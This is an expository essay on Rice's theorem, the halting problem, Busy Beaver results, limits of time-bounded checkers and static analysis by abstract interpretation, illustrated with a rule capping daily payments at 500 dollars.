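# Undecidability and program checking: what the theorems rule out and what monitoring can still establish

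## What Rice's theorem says about programs

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, which studies what algorithms can and cannot work out. It concerns questions about what programs do, such as whether a program ever stops or ever takes some forbidden step. If the answer to such a question is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others, then no algorithm answers it correctly for every program. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in his doctoral thesis at Syracuse University and later published it in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953). The theorem rests on an older one, usually credited to Alan Turing, that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever stop.

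### Programs and their properties

A program is a finite text in a programming language, so another program can take it as input, as a compiler does. Given an input, a computer follows the program step by step, and the run either ends, perhaps with a result, or goes on forever. Rice's theorem assumes that the language can express any computation, as ordinary programming languages can, and that the machine never runs out of memory or time.

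Syntactic properties of a program are properties of its text, such as containing an if-then-else statement or being under a thousand characters long. An algorithm can check both of these by reading the text. Semantic properties depend only on what the program does, such as whether it stops on input 0 or returns the square of every whole number it receives. Two programs that behave alike either both have a given semantic property or both lack it, even if one computes squares by multiplying and the other by adding up odd numbers.

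Suppose a company uses a program to pay out requested amounts, and the program must never pay more than 500 dollars in a day. The input is a file of requests, which may include standing orders that never expire. Each payment is an action with an amount and a date, and the sequence of actions in one run is the program's trace. A trace that begins with 200 dollars on 3 March, 250 dollars on 3 March and 400 dollars on 4 March has kept the rule so far, but another payment of 100 dollars dated 3 March would break it. The property "never pays more than 500 dollars in a day, whatever the input" is semantic, while "contains a line that compares the day's total with 500" is syntactic. A program can have either property without the other. The comparison may be in code that never runs, and a program that makes one payment of 20 dollars and stops will stay within the limit without comparing anything.

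### Decidable and confirmable

A property of programs is decidable if one algorithm, given any program at all, always finishes and correctly answers yes or no. A weaker condition often matters more in practice. A property is confirmable if some algorithm eventually answers yes for every program that has it and never answers yes for a program that lacks it. On a program that lacks the property, the algorithm may simply run forever. (Textbooks call such properties semi-decidable or recursively enumerable.)

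Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, puts the same idea in terms of evidence. A property is confirmable exactly when every program that has it also has a finite certificate, which a procedure that always finishes can check. For "stops on input 0", the certificate is a number of steps, and the procedure runs the program for that many steps to see whether it stops. Finding a certificate can take arbitrarily long.

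If a property and its negation are both confirmable, the property is decidable. We can decide it by alternating single steps of the two confirming algorithms until one succeeds, which must eventually happen.

### Why no algorithm decides halting

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Halting is confirmable, since one can run the program and wait. To see that it is not decidable, suppose that some algorithm D decides it. Given a program p and an input x, D always finishes, and returns "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if it does not.

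A program C can use D as a subroutine. C takes a program p as input and calls D to find out whether p stops when given its own text. If D returns "yes", C loops forever. If D returns "no", C stops.

Now we run C on its own text. If D returns "yes" for this run, C loops forever, so D was wrong. If D returns "no", C stops, so D was wrong. Therefore no D can be right about every program. The argument doesn't depend on how D works, and a more sophisticated D only yields a different C.

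Strachey (1965) compressed this proof into a routine of a few lines in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, and concluded that the function giving the right answers "cannot exist". That goes too far, as a reader named H. G. ApSimon replied in an exchange that egdaylight recounts. Every program either stops or does not, so a complete table of right answers exists mathematically, but no program can compute it. The facts about each program remain definite, and undecidability limits only what a general method can find out about them.

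Halting is confirmable but not decidable, so its opposite, running forever, is not even confirmable. Some endless runs can still be recognised. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that an observer can spot when a program is caught in a repeating loop. The difficult runs neither stop nor repeat, such as a search through ever larger numbers for one that does not exist.

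The same article corrects the usual history. Turing's *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) does not discuss halting, because Turing designed his machines to print the digits of a number forever. He proved that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a given symbol, and he used this to show that no general process can tell which formulas of first-order logic are provable. Hamkins and Nenu treat the printing problem as closely related to halting, because printing a special symbol can serve as the signal to stop. They find the familiar self-referential proof in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook and the name "halting problem" in Martin Davis's 1958 textbook. Turing's version is arguably more useful here, because replacing "prints the symbol 0" with "makes a forbidden payment" turns it into a question about compliance.

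### From halting to every semantic property

A property is trivial if all programs have it or none do. By Rice's theorem, every semantic property that is not trivial is undecidable. The standard proof turns a decider for such a property into a decider for halting.

Let P be the property, and suppose an algorithm A decides it. Consider first the silent program, which runs forever and never does anything visible. Assume that it lacks P. (If it has P, work with the opposite property, which A also decides once its answers are swapped.) Since P is not trivial, some program has it; pick one and call it q. Now take any program M and any input w, and write a new program R:

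```
R(x):
    run M on w, showing nothing
    then run q on x
```

R can be written by pasting texts together. This always finishes, whatever M does, because it doesn't require running R. If M stops on w, R reaches its second line and behaves on every input x exactly as q does. Since P is semantic and q has it, R has it too. If M never stops on w, R never reaches its second line, so it behaves exactly like the silent program and therefore lacks P.

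Given the text of R, A would answer "yes" if M stops on w and "no" if it does not. A would therefore decide halting for every M and w. No algorithm can do this, so A does not exist.

Suppose P is "returns the square of every whole number". Then R is a correct squaring program exactly when M stops, and M can be any program. An algorithm that graded squaring programs without error would therefore also have to determine whether any given program stops. The argument fails for syntactic properties because R's text includes the text of M. When M stops, R behaves like q, but R may contain an if-then-else statement even if q has none.

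Rice stated his theorem for sets of numbers that programs list. If some but not all such sets have a property, no general method can tell, from a program that lists a set, whether the set has that property. Rice also wrote that no general method can obtain "any information about the set" from the program, which is too strong if taken literally. The first theorem in his paper shows that a general method can confirm that a set contains the number k, by running the program until k appears. Rice's theorem rules out methods that work on every program and always give a yes-or-no answer. People who cite it tend to leave out his sentence about narrower methods: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

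### Programs that act without returning a result

Rice's original version of the theorem covers properties of the values a program produces when its computations finish. This does not suit the payment program well, because with standing orders in its file it may run for years, sending money out of the account without returning anything.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) therefore restate the theorem for traces in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They define a program's behaviour as a mapping from each input to a trace, which may be finite or infinite and is defined even if the run never ends. Any property that depends only on this behaviour, and that some programs have and others lack, is undecidable. The proof is the one above, with R simulating M without performing any action and then acting as q does. It still works because a trace records the actions and their order but not the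 time between them, so the time R spends simulating M does not appear in the trace. The theorem does not cover rules with a step limit, such as "makes no payment in its first million steps", which can be checked by running the program for a million steps.

For the payment rule, let q be a program that pays 501 dollars on a single date. R runs M on w without paying anything, then pays 501 dollars if M stops, so R breaks the limit exactly when M stops on w. An algorithm that could determine, for every program, whether it ever pays more than 500 dollars in a day would therefore decide halting, so no such algorithm exists.

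Programs with the same structure as R need not look contrived. Pérez-Acle gives one that takes only a few lines, here adapted to payments. It goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, looks for one that is not the sum of two primes, and makes the forbidden payment if it finds one. This program keeps the limit exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted. Mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so any test of reasonable length will find nothing wrong, even though the code is plain enough for a student to read in a minute. Somebody may yet prove the conjecture and so show that this program keeps the limit, but Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that would settle the question for every program.

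### Confirming a violation and confirming compliance

Undecidability alone does not show which half of the question is at fault. For a "never" rule it is only one half.

A checker can confirm any violation of the payment limit. It lists all possible input files and runs the program on the first file for one step, then on the first two for two steps each, then on the first three for three steps each, and so on. If the program overpays on any file, some round will run it on that file for long enough that the violation appears in the trace. That file and the number of steps are a short certificate of the violation.

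No procedure can confirm compliance for every program that complies. Suppose one could, eventually answering yes for every program that keeps the limit and for no other. Let R be the program that runs M and then pays 501 dollars. R complies exactly when M never stops, so the procedure would confirm that M runs forever for every M that does, which the halting proof shows is impossible. Amer and colleagues prove this pair of results for harmful actions in general, both for a fixed input and for all inputs together.

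Watching a program for longer cannot establish that it never overpays. A program that has run for a thousand days without overpaying may still overpay on day 1,001. The argument covers every other procedure too, including those that read the program's text and search for proofs. Pérez-Acle uses the same construction to show that, for any non-trivial semantic property, the side that contains the silent program is not confirmable, because a program that has done nothing so far may still act later.

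He also shows how to build a compliant program that a given certification scheme misses, provided the scheme has checkable certificates and never certifies an overpaying program. The program searches for a certificate of its own compliance under that scheme and pays 501 dollars if it finds one. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own text in this way. If a certificate existed, the program would find it and overpay, so the scheme would have certified an overpaying program. No certificate therefore exists, and the program complies because it searches forever and never pays anything. Its length is about that of the scheme's verifier plus a constant. One can extend the scheme to cover this program, but the extended scheme then misses another compliant program built the same way.

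### Sound, complete and exact checkers

A checker is any procedure that clears or rejects programs, or single actions, based on a rule. For the payment rule, a sound checker never clears a program that can pay more than 500 dollars in a day. A complete checker clears every program that stays within the limit. An exact checker is sound and complete, and it always finishes. Rejecting something that follows the rule is a false alarm, and clearing something that breaks it is a miss.

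Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A checker that rejects every program is sound, and one that clears every program is complete. Rice's theorem rules out an exact checker for the payment limit and for every other non-trivial semantic property. A sound checker that always finishes must therefore raise infinitely many false alarms. If there were only finitely many, listing those programs as exceptions would make the checker exact. By the same reasoning, a complete checker that always finishes must have infinitely many misses. Amer and colleagues, who say "permissive" instead of "complete", prove the corresponding statement for software that screens texts before delivery.

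"Infinitely many" is a count over all possible programs, most of which nobody will ever write. Amer and colleagues stress that it puts no lower bound on the average error rate in use. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction comes from programs built to defeat the checker rather than from typical ones. This is weak evidence about practice, because programmers don't submit random programs, but it does count against concluding from the theorem that checkers will fail often.

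### Safety and liveness

The payment limit is a safety property, a rule of the form "this never happens". When a run breaks such a rule, a finite part of the trace is enough to establish the violation, and nothing the program does afterwards can undo it. Here, that part ends with the payment that takes a day's total past 500 dollars.

The company presumably also wants every valid request to lead eventually to a payment. This is a liveness property, a rule of the form "this eventually happens". No finite part of a trace can violate it, because an unpaid request may still be paid later. For a single request, the asymmetry is reversed. If the payment eventually arrives, waiting will confirm it, but no method can confirm in every case that a payment will never arrive.

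Over an unlimited supply of requests, neither paying every request nor failing to pay one is confirmable, as Pérez-Acle shows with two small constructions. The first program responds to any request by running M on w silently and then paying. If M never stops, the program never pays, so a procedure that confirmed failures to pay would confirm that M runs forever. The second program responds to request number n by running M on w for n steps, then pays if M is still running and loops forever if M has stopped. If M never stops, the program pays every request. If M stops after s steps, every request from number s onwards goes unpaid. A procedure that confirmed that the program pays every request would therefore also confirm that M runs forever.

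The central problem of Turing's 1936 paper, whether a machine keeps printing digits forever, has this form too. Hamkins and Nenu note that it is strictly harder than the halting problem, because an algorithm given the correct answer to every halting question still could not decide it.

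## From all programs to one program

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that is right about every program, so every algorithm fails on some program. That program can differ from one algorithm to the next. The halting proof, for example, starts from an algorithm D and constructs a program C on which D fails. Some other algorithm is right about C, because no program exists on which every algorithm fails.

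To see why, take any program and two simple algorithms, one that always prints "yes" and one that always prints "no". One of them is right about whether the program keeps the payment limit, and since it always finishes, it decides the question for this program. We may not know which one is right, so the argument is useless in practice. The same argument works for any finite list of programs. A thousand programs have 2^1000 possible lists of yes-or-no answers, one of which is correct, and an algorithm can contain that list. The question can therefore be undecidable only for an infinite collection of programs. For a single program, the useful question is whether anyone can find a proof.

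*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, draws a comparison with mathematics. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras's theorem.

Proofs also have a limit. Suppose a proof system, meaning a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check, can verify any finite calculation and never proves anything false about programs. If it could prove, for every program, either that the program halts or that it runs forever, we could decide halting by listing all its proofs until the right one turned up. Halting is undecidable, so every such system leaves some program unsettled. Which program depends on the system, and a stronger system may settle it.

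An unsettled program must run forever, because if it halted, the record of its run would prove that it did. Similarly, if a program broke the payment limit, a finite record of its run would prove the violation. So if a sound system can prove neither that a program keeps the limit nor that it breaks it, the program keeps it.

### A kernel with a proof

The best-known proof about a working program concerns seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the computer's memory and decides which programs may use which resources. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced that they had proved that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet a precise specification. They also proved that every call to the kernel finishes, which is a halting question.

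This does not conflict with the halting theorem, because Klein's team worked out a proof for this one kernel and did not use a general halting decider. The work took about 20 person-years, including the tools, and a proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a formal proof) verified the proof. The team also designed the kernel with the proof in mind and avoided features of C that make reasoning difficult. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of assembly code worked correctly. Any proof about a program depends on such assumptions and on the specification, but this limitation is unrelated to undecidability.

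### Every five-state machine

An online collaboration, most of whose contributors have no academic post, has settled halting for an entire class of programs, the Turing machines with five states. Such a machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. A table with ten entries, one for each combination of state and symbol, gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The machine starts on a tape of zeros and halts if it reaches a blank table entry.

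In 1962 Tibor Radó asked how long such a machine can run before halting. The Busy Beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting machine with n states takes. If we know S(n), we can decide whether an n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine that is still running after that will never stop. No algorithm can therefore compute S(n) for every n, but people can still prove particular values. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Radó wrote in 1963 that the situation for four states seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof for four states in 1983, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the value for five.

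*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) = 47,176,870. Each of the ten table entries has 21 possibilities, so there are 21^10 tables, or about 16.7 trillion. Most are redundant. The enumeration starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches a blank entry, then makes one copy of the machine for each way of filling it. Tables that differ only in entries the machine never reaches, or only in the names of the states, count as one. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

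Each machine then goes through a series of programs that the collaboration calls deciders. A decider returns "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown", and no decider has to work on every machine. Showing that a machine halts is the easier task, because a modern computer can run 47 million steps quickly. To show that a machine never halts, most of the deciders look for a set of configurations, where a configuration consists of the state, the head's position and the contents of the tape. The set must include the starting configuration and contain no halting one, and no step may lead out of it. If such a set exists, the machine never halts. The set may include configurations that the machine never visits, which often makes it much simpler to describe than the actual run. For example, if a machine only moves right over zeros, the description "in state A, with only zeros on the tape" is enough.

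All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. The proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

With so many cases, an error could easily go unnoticed. Brady had examined his last four-state machines from printouts and determined "to the author's satisfaction" that none of them would stop. An attempt at five states in 2003 relied on about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal. For the 2024 proof, a contributor known as mxdys wrote the enumeration and the deciders in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), proved them correct there and ran them inside it, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A sceptic has to trust Coq and read a 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions. According to *TMBR* (2026), BusyBeaverWiki's monthly digest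 of this research, contributors finished translating the proof into Lean, another proof assistant, in July 2026, and Marcelo Fornet did most of the work using the AI model Claude. The argument is the same, so the translation mainly guards against a fault in Coq.

Nobody knew beforehand that this would succeed, because the five-state machines might have included one whose halting depended on some famous unsolved problem. Blanchard and colleagues call it lucky that there was no such machine.

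Settling every six-state machine seems out of reach. Of the roughly 33 billion that remain after the same reduction, 1,214 were still unsettled in February 2026 by BusyBeaverWiki's count. More have been settled since, partly by AI solvers, according to BusyBeaverWiki's draft for September. One of the unsettled machines, Antihydra, in effect computes a sequence of numbers that starts from 8. An even number x is followed by 3x/2 and an odd one by (3x − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60. The machine halts if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If each number were equally likely to be odd or even, independently of the others, the chance of the machine still halting would be less than one in 10^224,000,000. Almost everyone therefore expects Antihydra to run forever, but nobody can prove it, and the question resembles the Collatz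 conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to settle for decades.

An exact description of what such a machine does may also fail to show whether it halts. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge built a system that found rules for 11 six-state machines and proved them in Lean, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026). The rules compress many steps of the computation into one, but it is still unknown whether the 11 machines halt.

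### Goldbach's conjecture and the limits of set theory

Some programs are hard because somebody built a hard problem into them. One is Pérez-Acle's program that overpays only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Busy Beaver researchers have tried to make such programs as small as possible. An early version had 4,888 states, according to *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021). Leng (2024) used Lean to verify a 27-state machine that halts exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is false, then reduced it to 25 states. Anyone who knew S(25) could in principle settle the conjecture by running this machine for that many steps, but S(25) is far too large for any physical computer to count to.

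Pérez-Acle ran his version with limits from ten to a million steps, and it passed every time. The longest run checked all the even numbers up to 2,000,004. He also wrote a control program that acts if it finds a square of one million or more, and the test detected the violation at step 1,001. So the test can detect violations that occur within the step limit.

A reviewer who must approve or reject the Goldbach program today does not know enough to approve it, but nobody has shown that the missing knowledge is impossible to obtain.

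For other machines there is a proven barrier. Most of mathematics can rest on the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF. We can build a machine that lists every ZF proof and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1, so it halts exactly when the axioms contradict each other. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent ZF cannot prove its own consistency.

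Researchers have made these machines much smaller over the past decade. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, started with 7,910 states, relying on a result by Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. Stefan O'Rear soon reduced this to 748. Aaronson, in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*, credits an undergraduate, Johannes Riebel, with the first careful write-up of O'Rear's result. The record stood at 432 states in August 2025. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, it then fell four times in ten days in October 2026, to 335, 254, 230 and 215, and AI systems helped with the last three. The wiki links to a Rocq file for the 215-state machine. These numbers are the same for ZFC, which adds the axiom of choice.

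A machine with 215 states has a table of 430 entries, which would fit on a few printed pages. The smallest machine whose halting ZF cannot settle may be much smaller. It must have at least six states, since the proof for five-state machines uses nothing that ZF could not express. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Aaronson wonders whether seven or so states might be enough.

Suppose a payment program silently runs the 215-state machine and pays 501 dollars if it halts. If ZF is consistent, which few mathematicians doubt, the program keeps the limit, but ZF cannot prove that it does. We can get a stronger theory by adding to ZFC an axiom that certain very large infinite sets, called subtle cardinals, exist. This theory proves that ZFC is consistent and hence that the program keeps the limit. However, BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine for which even this theory cannot settle whether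 it halts. Whether we can clear such a program therefore depends on which axioms we trust.

### What a time or memory limit changes

So far we have assumed that programs have unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. Once we bound either one, every question of this kind becomes decidable.

Suppose a program uses at most m bits of memory, counting its current place in the code, and receives no new input while it runs. It can be in at most 2^m configurations. If it has not broken the rule after 2^m steps, it has been in some configuration twice, and since it is deterministic, it will repeat the same loop forever. Running it for 2^m steps therefore settles whether it ever breaks the rule. This is practical for very small systems. Pérez-Acle classified all 2,744 possible models with three states and found that 1,850 never perform the forbidden action and 894 do. But the number of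 configurations doubles with every extra bit. With 300 bits there are about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a kilobyte holds over 8,000 bits.

We can find out whether a program breaks the payment rule within a time limit of T steps by running it for T steps. For many programs, we can get the answer sooner by reading the code, but Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can do this for every program and always be right.

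Suppose D is a checker that takes a program and a number T, always finishes, and correctly says whether the program keeps the rule for its first T steps. Given D and T, we can write a program d that contains T and can refer to its own text:

```
d:
    run D on the text of d and the number T, showing nothing
    if D returns "keeps the rule", pay 501 dollars
    if D returns "breaks the rule", do nothing
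```

If D returns its verdict early enough, d can still make that verdict wrong. After "keeps the rule", d pays 501 dollars before step T, and after "breaks the rule", it never pays anything. D can therefore be right only if its verdict comes too late for d to act on within T steps. In that case d is still waiting when the T steps run out, so it has kept the rule and "keeps the rule" is correct. D must therefore run for about T steps on d. The bound is approximate because running D inside another program takes longer, by a constant factor on the usual theoretical model of a computer.

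This is the halting proof with a step limit added. It seriously limits checkers because d is short. Only the number T in its text depends on the step limit, and even a trillion takes only 40 binary digits to write. A program that would fit on a page can therefore force a checker to work through a trillion steps.

Pérez-Acle built an adversary of this kind for each of eight checkers, with limits T from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for all T steps was right every time. The other seven were wrong about their own adversaries at every limit. These included one that ran the program for half the allowed steps, one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, one that judged by the program's length and one that answered at random. The adversary for the half-time checker performed the forbidden action after the checker had returned its verdict, three steps past the halfway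 mark.

It follows that, in the worst case, a check that is always right can't be much faster than running the program in isolation for T steps. A checker that is much faster on every program must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer. Similarly, a checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory needs roughly m bits itself. The theorem doesn't cover average running time or the time needed to check evidence that someone else supplies. Whether every program has a short, quickly checkable certificate of how it behaves within T steps is an open question in complexity theory.

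### How often hard cases occur

CSER claims that it "takes deliberate effort" to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. The Goldbach and set-theory machines fit this description, but nobody designed Antihydra, which turned up in a list of all six-state machines. Hard questions can evidently arise by accident in very small programs. Still, only 1,214 machines out of 33 billion, or about one in 27 million, are unsettled.

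Pérez-Acle measured something closer to everyday checking: how often a short test run misses an unsafe program. He simulated 2.2 million random programs for a simple computer with a few registers, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 per cent of them ever performed the forbidden action. A test of 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2 per cent of those with 24. At length 24, the share missed fell to 2.9 per cent with 16 steps and 0.2 per cent with 32. Tests of 64 steps missed two programs in the whole collection, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Random programs that perform the forbidden action mostly do so early, typically between the second and the sixth step.

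These figures leave out every program whose true behaviour Pérez-Acle could not establish. This was unavoidable, because errors can't be counted without knowing the right answers, but it removes the programs that would be hard to check. A program that first overpaid after a billion steps would probably have been excluded. The Busy Beaver results show that long delays are possible even in tiny programs. The five-state champion is still running after 47 million steps, although it eventually halts.

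In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (2013), Hamkins and Miasnikov prove a much stronger statement about how rare the hard cases are. The programs are Turing machines whose tape has a left end, and a machine crashes if its head moves past that end. A fast algorithm correctly decides halting for almost all of these machines, meaning that the share it covers approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows. The algorithm also recognises which machines it covers, so it never guesses.

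The proof works by showing that almost all of these machines crash early. A machine with a very large number of states and a random table will very probably enter a new state at each of its first k steps, because it has used only a few of the states available. The table entry for a new state is random, so the head is equally likely to move left or right. The head therefore takes a random walk starting at the end of the tape, and by a theorem of George Pólya such a walk eventually runs off the end with probability one. By choosing k large enough, and then enough states, we can make the share of machines that crash before repeating a state as close to 100 per cent as we like. The algorithm finds these machines by running every machine for as many steps as it has states.

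Almost every program is easy here because its head falls off the tape before the program repeats a state. The algorithm does not cover machines that repeat a state before they halt or crash. A program that runs a loop more than once will normally do this, and useful programs contain many such loops.

The result also depends on the tape having a left end. Many textbooks use a tape that is endless in both directions, so the head cannot fall off, and Hamkins and Miasnikov say that their argument fails there. They leave open whether the conclusion still holds. For every version of the model, they can prove only the much weaker result that about 13.5 per cent of large machines never halt, because no entry in their tables leads to the halting state. (The exact limit is 1/e², because each of the 2n entries avoids the halting state with probability n/(n + 1).) They call the dependence on the model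 unsatisfactory and point out that one could get a similar result for C++. If every text counted as a C++ program, almost all programs would fail to compile, and a checker could be right about nearly all of them by rejecting bad syntax.

Any problem can be made to look easy by changing how its questions are numbered. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set of numbers almost decidable if an algorithm can settle membership on a decidable collection that includes nearly all numbers. Suppose we number the hard questions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and let every other number stand for a question whose answer is "no". An algorithm that handles only those other numbers covers nearly all numbers without answering any of the hard questions. A claim about "almost all programs" therefore means little until we know how the programs were counted and whether the majority includes the ones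 we care about.

Even programs written in good faith and submitted for checking often run for a long time before they act. A payment program may contain a routine for annual bonuses that first runs after billions of steps, so a short test will not reveal a mistake in it.

An author who wants to get a program past a checker needs only one that it misjudges. If the company tests programs for 128 steps, the author can add a loop that counts to 200 before the illegal payment. If the company raises the limit to a million, the author can make the loop count higher. If it replaces the test with a cleverer checker that always gives a verdict within the time allowed, the author can use the construction of d to build, from that checker, a program it gets wrong. The checker's error rate on random programs may stay at zero even while it is wrong about everything this author submits.

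## Analysing a program without running it

A checker can avoid being wrong about a program like d, which pays 501 dollars only if the checker clears it. It can answer "proved" or "not proved" rather than "keeps the rule" or "breaks the rule". If it answers "not proved", d pays nothing and stays within the limit. The checker has then raised a false alarm, but it has not cleared a program that overpays.

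Static analysis examines a program's text without running it. A sound static analyser is incomplete. If it proves that a program follows a rule, that result is conclusive, but if it finds no proof, either the program breaks the rule or the analyser was too weak to show that it doesn't.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives a simple example for the rule that a program must eventually halt. An analyser that accepts only programs that halt within 100 steps never accepts one that runs forever, but it also rejects every program that takes longer to halt.

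### The payment program with intervals

*Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) sets out a general method for building sound analysers that are less crude than this. The analyser goes through the program instruction by instruction, keeping for each variable a description that covers every value it might have. For a whole number, this can be an interval such as [0, 500]. At each instruction the analyser computes new descriptions, which must cover every result the real instruction could produce and may cover more. If no described state breaks the rule, no real run breaks it. Otherwise the analyser reports "not proved", because the state that breaks the rule might not occur in a real run.

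Here is the part of the payment program that handles one day's requests. Each amount is a whole number of dollars, at least 1.

```
spent = 0
for each request today:
    read amount
    if spent + amount <= 500:
        pay amount
        spent = spent + amount
```

The program stays within the limit if `spent`, the total paid so far today, is at most 500 after every payment. It always is, because the program tests the new total before paying.

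An interval analyser starts with `spent` equal to 0. The test allows only amounts up to 500, so `spent` lies in [1, 500] after the first payment. The program may instead have refused the first request, so `spent` lies in [0, 500] when the second arrives. The analyser works out what passing the test implies for each variable. `spent` can be at most 499 because `amount` is at least 1, and `amount` can be as large as 500 because `spent` may be 0. After the test, `spent` therefore lies in [0, 499] and `amount` in [1, 500], so the analyser computes a range of [1, 999] for their sum and reports "not proved".

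This is a false alarm. The total could reach 999 only if `spent` were 499 and `amount` were 500, and the test rejects that pair. The analysis raises it because each number lies within its own interval, and separate intervals cannot record that the two never occur together.

An analyser can solve this problem by also keeping bounds on sums of variables. After the test, it can record that `spent + amount` is at most 500. The new value of `spent` is that sum, so the rule holds. Some analysers keep systems of linear inequalities between variables, known as convex polyhedra, but these can take far more time and memory than intervals.

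It also works to change the program. Suppose the body of the loop computes the new total first:

```
    read amount
    total = spent + amount
    if total <= 500:
        pay amount
        spent = total
```

The test now involves only one variable, `total`. If it passes, `total` is at most 500, whatever the intervals for `spent` and `amount` were. The program then assigns the value of `total` to `spent`, so plain intervals are enough to prove the rule.

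### Equal behaviour, different verdicts

The two versions make the same payments on every input, but the interval analyser clears only the second. Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026) write in *Elusive but Coverable* that the quality of an abstract interpretation depends on how the code is written.

By Rice's theorem, any useful analyser that always finishes must give different verdicts to some programs that behave identically. The programs it clears form a decidable set. If programs with the same behaviour always got the same verdict, being cleared would be a semantic property, and the only decidable semantic properties are the trivial ones, so the analyser would have to clear every program or none. When a sound analyser rejects a program that its author believes is correct, rewriting the program is therefore a reasonable response and not a way of cheating the check.

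Some abstractions lose nothing that matters to the result, as when one finds the last digit of a long product by keeping only the last digit at each step. Carpenter and Giacobazzi study the programs for which a given abstraction loses nothing that matters on a given set of inputs. They show that no algorithm can list exactly these programs, unless the abstraction keeps all information or none. However, an algorithm can list enough of them to include at least one program with each behaviour that occurs in the class. Programmers who kept to that list would lose some ways of writing a program but could still produce all of those behaviours.

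Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, describes a practical analysis that loses very little precision. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and engineers who need to bound a program's running time have to know which data will be in the cache when the program reads it. If the cache always discards the item that has gone unused for longest, the analysis can make two exact simplifications. To follow one item, it only needs to record which other items the program has used since last using that one, not their order. It can also ignore all but the smallest and largest of the sets that could arise this way, because the others don't affect the answer.

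The same analysis does approximate the program's branches, because it assumes that any path through them is possible. Suppose a program tests the same flag twice, each time reading item *a* if the flag is set and item *b* if not. The second read always finds its data in the cache. But the analysis also allows for an impossible run that reads *a* and then *b*, so it reports that the data may be absent.

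### Loops and widening

A program may go round a loop billions of times, so an analyser cannot follow every round separately. It looks instead for an invariant, a description that holds when the program first reaches the loop and that another round cannot make false. An invariant covers any number of rounds. (The closed sets of configurations that settled most of the five-state Turing machines are invariants too.)

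The usual way to find an invariant is to go round the loop with descriptions, enlarging them until they stop growing. In the first payment program, the interval for `spent` grows from [0, 0] to [0, 500] and then to [0, 999], where it stops. Other loops take much longer. Suppose the company numbers its payment slips from 0 to 42 and then starts again from 0:

```
slip = 0
repeat forever:
    if a request is waiting:
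        slip = slip + 1
        if slip > 42: slip = 0
```

The intervals for `slip` are [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on. An analyser could continue to 42, but with a billion slips this would take too long, and with a counter that never resets it would never finish. Cousot and Cousot's method therefore uses widening, which replaces a bound with infinity if it keeps growing. Here [0, 1] becomes [0, ∞), which another round cannot enlarge, so the search ends. The result is sound, but it has no upper limit, so the analyser cannot prove even that `slip` stays below 1,000.

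Analysers often go round the loop once more from the widened interval to recover some precision. This doesn't help here because `slip` keeps its old value in a round with no request waiting, and the widened interval allows that value to be any number from 0 upwards.

The example adapts one from Monniaux, who points out that the failure comes from the search method, not the intervals. The interval [0, 42] is an invariant and would prove the claim, but widening jumps past it. He also notes that, oddly, the proof succeeds if the analyser starts with less information. Given only that `slip` is between 0 and 42, it finds at once that another round stays within that range. With more elaborate descriptions such as polyhedra, even adding a variable that doesn't affect the others can make the result worse. Users find such failures hard to predict.

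An analyser does not need widening for a loop as simple as this one. The interval [0, h] is an invariant only if h is at least as large as the smaller of 42 and h + 1, and the smallest such h is 42. An equation solver can find this value directly.

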